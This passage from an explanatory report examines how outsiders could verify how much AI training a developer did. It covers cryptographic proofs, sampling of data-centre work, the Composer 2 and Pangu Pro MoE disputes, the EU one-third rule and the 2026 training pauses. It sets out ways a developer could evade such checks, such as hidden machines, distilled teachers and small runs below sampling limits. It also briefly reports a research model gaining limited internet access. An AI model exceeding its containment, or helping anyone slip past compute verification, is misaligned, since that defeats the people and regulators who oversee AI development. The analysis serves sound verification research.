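For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that all this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. Making the chips' arithmetic repeatable adds the most, and is the only part they measured from end to end. It slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, with a greater slowdown for longer texts. This is far less than the fivefold slowdown of OPEN-1B, probably in large part because the results only need to repeat on the same kind of chip.

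Proving one full training step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, so the verifier could demand only a few such proofs. Peigné and colleagues suggest ten, along with several hundred proofs of intermediate size and about 10,000 small ones that each check a single operation. They estimate that all of these together would use 0.33 per cent of the training budget.

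Nobody has built the system. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a working proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in the number formats that chips use, which nobody has done for a full language model. They also expect hardware faults to cause between 100 and 1,000 silent errors in a run of ten million GPU-hours, which could make an honest developer fail a check or give a dishonest one an excuse for failing.

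The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or RL. The RL gap is serious because RL compute is so hard to estimate from the weights. Peigné and colleagues suggest starting with RL on tasks that a program can score. If the developer commits to the random seeds in advance, the model's attempts become reproducible, and a proof could cover them too.

### Accounting for a data centre's other work

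A transcript covers only one run, and the developer's other chips could be training something else. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check them too. Devices on the network record the data that moves between chips, and the operator commits to these records before anyone examines them. The verifier then re-runs a random sample on isolated machines. One aim is to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer users).

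*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to make that distinction without revealing the developer's secrets. In ordinary inference, each output depends only on a frozen model, a small input and a small amount of computation. The paper calls such work compartmentalized and argues that a data centre can't stay within these limits during a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to evade the check.

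One of the paper's authors estimates that a large training run would exceed the limits by six or more orders of magnitude. Simple arithmetic supports this. An input of a million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes. To reproduce the final checkpoint of a run on a trillion tokens, the verifier would need a million times as much data. Training takes $6N$ FLOP per token, compared with $2N$ for inference, so the verifier would also need three million times as much computation.

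If a developer tried to split the run into pieces as small as ordinary answers, each piece would need the current state of the model as an input. For a trillion parameters, the weights take up 2 terabytes in bf16 and Adam's two running averages take up another 8 terabytes in fp32. The total is about five million times the 2 megabytes.

This margin depends on how much of the model's state changes, and some later training changes very little. Morris and colleagues used RL to improve a model by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes and would easily fit into an ordinary input. Evolution strategies could adjust such numbers without a backward pass. If the approved software accepts small add-ons such as LoRA, a developer might be able to train a model this way within the limits. This wouldn't refute the paper's claim, which is about frontier training runs, but a promise to stop all training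 would need tighter rules.

Random sampling also leaves some work unverified. If a verifier re-runs 1,000 pieces of work, chosen in proportion to chip time, and all of them match, it can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.3 per cent of the chip time went to anything else. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.3 per cent of a 90-day summer is about 650,000 chip-hours. The whole RL stage of Olmo 3 7B Think took 9,760 chip-hours, so the verifier would need a much larger sample to rule out a run of that size.

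### Machines outside the record

Records can cover only the machines the verifier knows about. Shavit noted in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many of those chips lacked the security features his plan needs, and governments might not be able to upgrade or even find them. The system could miss any training run small enough to be done on such chips.

That minimum is a bigger problem for later training than for pretraining. Eight unrecorded machines with eight chips each could provide about 138,000 GPU-hours in 90 days, enough for 14 RL stages like that of Olmo 3 7B Think. Smaller runs could go undetected even inside a recorded data centre, because the network devices that Peigné and colleagues propose monitor only the traffic between machines. Shiromani re-ran the OLMo 2 1B preference stage on two chips, which fit in a single machine.

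Hidden machines also make the distillation loophole easier to use. A developer could train a teacher on them all summer, then train the student for its 500 updates on recorded machines. The student's transcript would be complete and true, and every segment would pass a re-run. The remaining clue would be the training text, which came from a model with no records. An agreement could require the developer to identify the source of all synthetic training data and to provide records for any of its own models that wrote some of it. The developer could still claim that a person or someone else's model wrote the teacher's text, and a transcript can't show who wrote it.

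## Public cases and rules that depend on the amount of later training

Few developers publish records as complete as those of OPEN-1B. In public disputes over how much later training a model received, people have mostly had only the developer's statements, and sometimes the weights, as evidence.

### Composer 2: a claim of much later training

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users noticed that an identifier in its API referred to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Willison (2026)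 reproduces a statement in which Moonshot confirmed the partnership and called Cursor's reinforcement learning "high-compute".

If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot had. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training, which started from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active on each token. Cursor continued its pretraining on a data mix dominated by code, first with sequences of 32,000 tokens and then up to 256,000, and ended this stage with a short round of SFT. It then trained all the parameters with RL on programming tasks, with several attempts at each task. The report's text gives no totals for tokens, updates or FLOP, so readers can't use it to recompute Robinson's figure of a quarter.

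An outsider could check some of these statements but not others.

| Statement | With API access only | With Composer's weights as well |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5 | Only clues, such as the identifier | Yes, with a lineage test against Kimi's public weights |
| Cursor trained all the parameters | No | In part: a low-rank weight delta would disprove it |
| A quarter of the compute came from the base | No | No |

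Cursor claimed to have done a lot of training. A high enough lower bound on the amount of training could support that claim, but the bound would be far too low, because a few large updates can move the weights as far as many small ones.

The technical report indicates that each RL update changed the weights only slightly. At every step, Cursor sent the machines that generate attempts a compressed list of differences from the previous weights. The list took up only "a handful of gigabytes". If a handful means five, that is about 0.25 per cent of the 2.1 terabytes that this trillion-parameter model occupies in bf16.

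These lists would be better evidence of the amount of RL than the final weights. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the generation and received the updates. Any logs it kept could provide an independent count of the RL updates and the tokens generated, but not of the continued pretraining.

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. It started from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor says that 85 per cent of the model's total compute went into additional training and RL. If both percentages are accurate and use the same figure for Kimi, Cursor's own compute nearly doubled between the two versions, from 3 to 5.7 times the base model's.

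Comparing the two models' distances from Kimi would be a poor check on that increase. Composer 2's continued pretraining used AdamW, while Composer 2.5's used Muon, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. The newer model also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and used a form of on-policy self-distillation. When an attempt contains a mistake, Cursor inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains the model to match, without the hint, the predictions it makes with the hint. Computing the predictions with the hint takes compute that a count of updates would miss.

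Cursor also describes an online RL process that deploys an improved checkpoint several times a day. A published hash of the deployed model would be out of date within hours, and a verifier monitoring the API would see frequent changes that nobody had tried to hide.

### Pangu Pro MoE: from similar weights to trillions of tokens

Cursor confirmed where its model came from, but Huawei rejected a similar allegation. On 4 July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, an open 72-billion-parameter model from Huawei. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in the analysis, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In upcycling, a developer turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, typically by copying its MLP blocks to create the experts, and then trains it further.

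The method computes the standard deviation of the weights in each of a layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output). This gives four curves per model, with one point per layer. It rescales each curve to mean zero and variance one, then correlates it with the other model's corresponding curve. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The MLP weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar curves. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that the post also cited a copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's released code.

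Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab said it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using open-source code, which it said it had licensed and marked properly. Reusing code without the weights could explain the copyright notice, but it doesn't explain the curves.

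The curves are evidence of descent, but weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.927 may suggest. Two matrices can have the same standard deviation without sharing any weights. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models score above 0.9, and some pairs within the Qwen family came close to 0.9. The test that linked Miqu-70B to Llama 2 matched individual hidden units and had a known false-alarm rate. Bin Adil and Aamir, looking back on the dispute, say that people argued over the score for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, and that no neutral party could repeat the calculation.

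Yoon and colleagues checked that the curves can survive further training. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same curves as its base. A mixture-of-experts model that Qwen's developers had openly upcycled from a smaller model also had curves similar to the original's, though the match was less close. These cases support the idea that a descendant of Qwen2.5-14B would still resemble it, but they don't show how quickly the resemblance fades as training continues.

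The paper nevertheless claims that the fingerprint persisted through 13 trillion tokens of further training (15 trillion in its conclusion). That number comes from Huawei's technical documentation, which the paper accuses of fabrication. If Huawei did start from Qwen and misreported it, the token count may be wrong too. A copy of Qwen trained on 100 billion more tokens could also have a correlation of 0.927, and probably more easily than one trained on 13 trillion more.

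To estimate the amount of later training from the curves, someone would have to upcycle Qwen2.5-14B, train it for known numbers of tokens and record how the correlation falls. The estimate would still depend on the learning rate and the data, as estimates from distance do. The evidence in this dispute bears on whether Pangu descends from Qwen, but gives almost no information about how much training came afterwards.

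### The EU's one-third rule

In European law, who is responsible for a model can depend on the amount of later training. The EU's AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly.

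By Cursor's own figures, Composer 2's later training was nine times this threshold, and Composer 2.5's was 17 times. A company may want to advertise that it did a large share of a model's training, but that share would also make it a provider if it offers the model in the EU.

The one-third rule covers only companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, states that later training by the original provider never creates a new model under the guidelines. A developer that trained its own snapshot further after promising not to would therefore not trigger the rule, however much compute it used.

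If a modifier does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed number, which depends on whether the original counts as a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column below converts the thresholds into tokens for a model with 32 billion active parameters.

| Original model, training compute unknown | Threshold for the modification | Equivalent training |
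|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 17 trillion tokens |
| Without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 170 billion tokens |

#### What counts as training compute

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For ordinary general-purpose models, it is the compute that directly contributes to weight updates. For models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it is cumulative compute, which also includes synthetic data generation.

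| Counted in cumulative compute | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training behind any weights that the developer merged or started from | Training the teacher used in distillation |
| | Training reward models, and experiments that only taught the staff something |

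The cumulative definition is close to the intermediate rule for distillation, because it counts the compute a teacher uses to generate private data but not the compute used to train the teacher. In the earlier example of a hidden teacher, the counted compute is about 2 per cent of the compute needed to pretrain a model of the student's size on 2 trillion tokens. Training the teacher took ten times as much compute as that pretraining, but it doesn't count. A company could therefore stay far below the one-third threshold while relying on a much larger training run.

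It is less clear how to count RL under the narrower definition. An update requires the model's attempts, but the model generates them before the update, and the annex on counting doesn't mention them. In Gill and colleagues' customer-service run, generation took 89 per cent of the FLOP, so including it could make the total about nine times as large.

#### Who does the estimating

The modifier makes the estimate itself. It can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization, or it can use the $6NT$ rule. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent, and the modifier should document its assumptions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers also have to keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

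A 30 per cent margin is small compared with the errors in estimates from weights, but it can still matter near the threshold. For example, Llemma's training after Llama 2 used 37.5 per cent as many tokens as Llama 2's pretraining. If one outside company had done all of that later training and reported this figure, the true share could be between 26 and 49 per cent.

A company that says it stayed under one third is claiming an upper bound, so a regulator who doubts it needs records. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre released in October 2025, includes work on measuring training compute and on the difficulty of verifying declared and undeclared runs. Regulators could also measure how much a modified model's test scores or individual answers differ from the original's. That would be closer to what the Commission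 cares about, but someone would have to decide how much change makes a new model. A small amount of RL can also change behaviour a great deal.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Mayer Brown's review of the changes, *EU AI Act News* (2026), mentions no change to the one-third rule.

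### The pauses of 2026

The EU rule allows a developer to do any amount of training if it accepts the duties that follow, while a pause forbids some training altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in late 2026, and outsiders know about them mainly from the companies' own statements.

#### OpenAI's eleven days

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These safeguards are meant for containment and don't show that training stopped in September.

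The pause covered only the most capable models. OpenAI could still fine-tune smaller models, including those in its products, which would have changed their weights. A change in a product model on 25 September would therefore not have been evidence of a breach.

For the paused models, the permitted number of updates was zero, so a plain hash is more useful than it is for a 500-update security fix. OpenAI could have published hashes of its latest checkpoints on 20 September, then shown an auditor that each run resumed from the same file on 1 October. This would establish that the resumed runs did not build on weights trained during the pause, but it wouldn't rule out training a separate copy during the pause. Even 1,000 chips provide 264,000 chip-hours in eleven days, enough for 27 RL stages like that of Olmo 3 7B Think.

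No test of the weights could check the other half of the promise, which concerns evaluation, because evaluating a model doesn't change its weights. An auditor would need logs of what the chips ran, and a central system that can halt jobs might be a good place to keep those logs.

#### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues.

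That research can involve training many small models from random weights. The delay applies to pretraining, so further fine-tuning of existing models also appears to be allowed. Both kinds of work change weights. If Anthropic updated a deployed Claude model in December, the weight delta would show only that permitted training had taken place, and unchanged deployed weights would not rule out that the new run had begun.

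If the next model starts from random weights, no snapshot of it exists yet. An outsider who later obtained its weights could show that it was unrelated to earlier models, but could not determine whether its training began in December or January.

The finishing date might reveal an early start if the run were large enough. Suppose a model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and the company had the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed. Training would take about 58 days. If the company finished the model 40 days after the announced start, the run must have begun earlier or used more chips. But the total compute and the number of chips would have to come from records.

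The boundary between small-scale research and the delayed run could also be disputed. Solar Open 2's developers transplanted weights from their previous model into a new one. If a company trained a small model as permitted research during a delay, then used its weights to start the large one in January, the large run would benefit from training done during the delay.

A developer could show that a training run began no earlier than January, and didn't start from a research model's weights, by generating the starting weights from a public random number that nobody knew before then. The verifier would re-run the first segment of training from those weights, then check later segments up to the finished model. This wouldn't rule out training text that came from a teacher model the developer trained in December.
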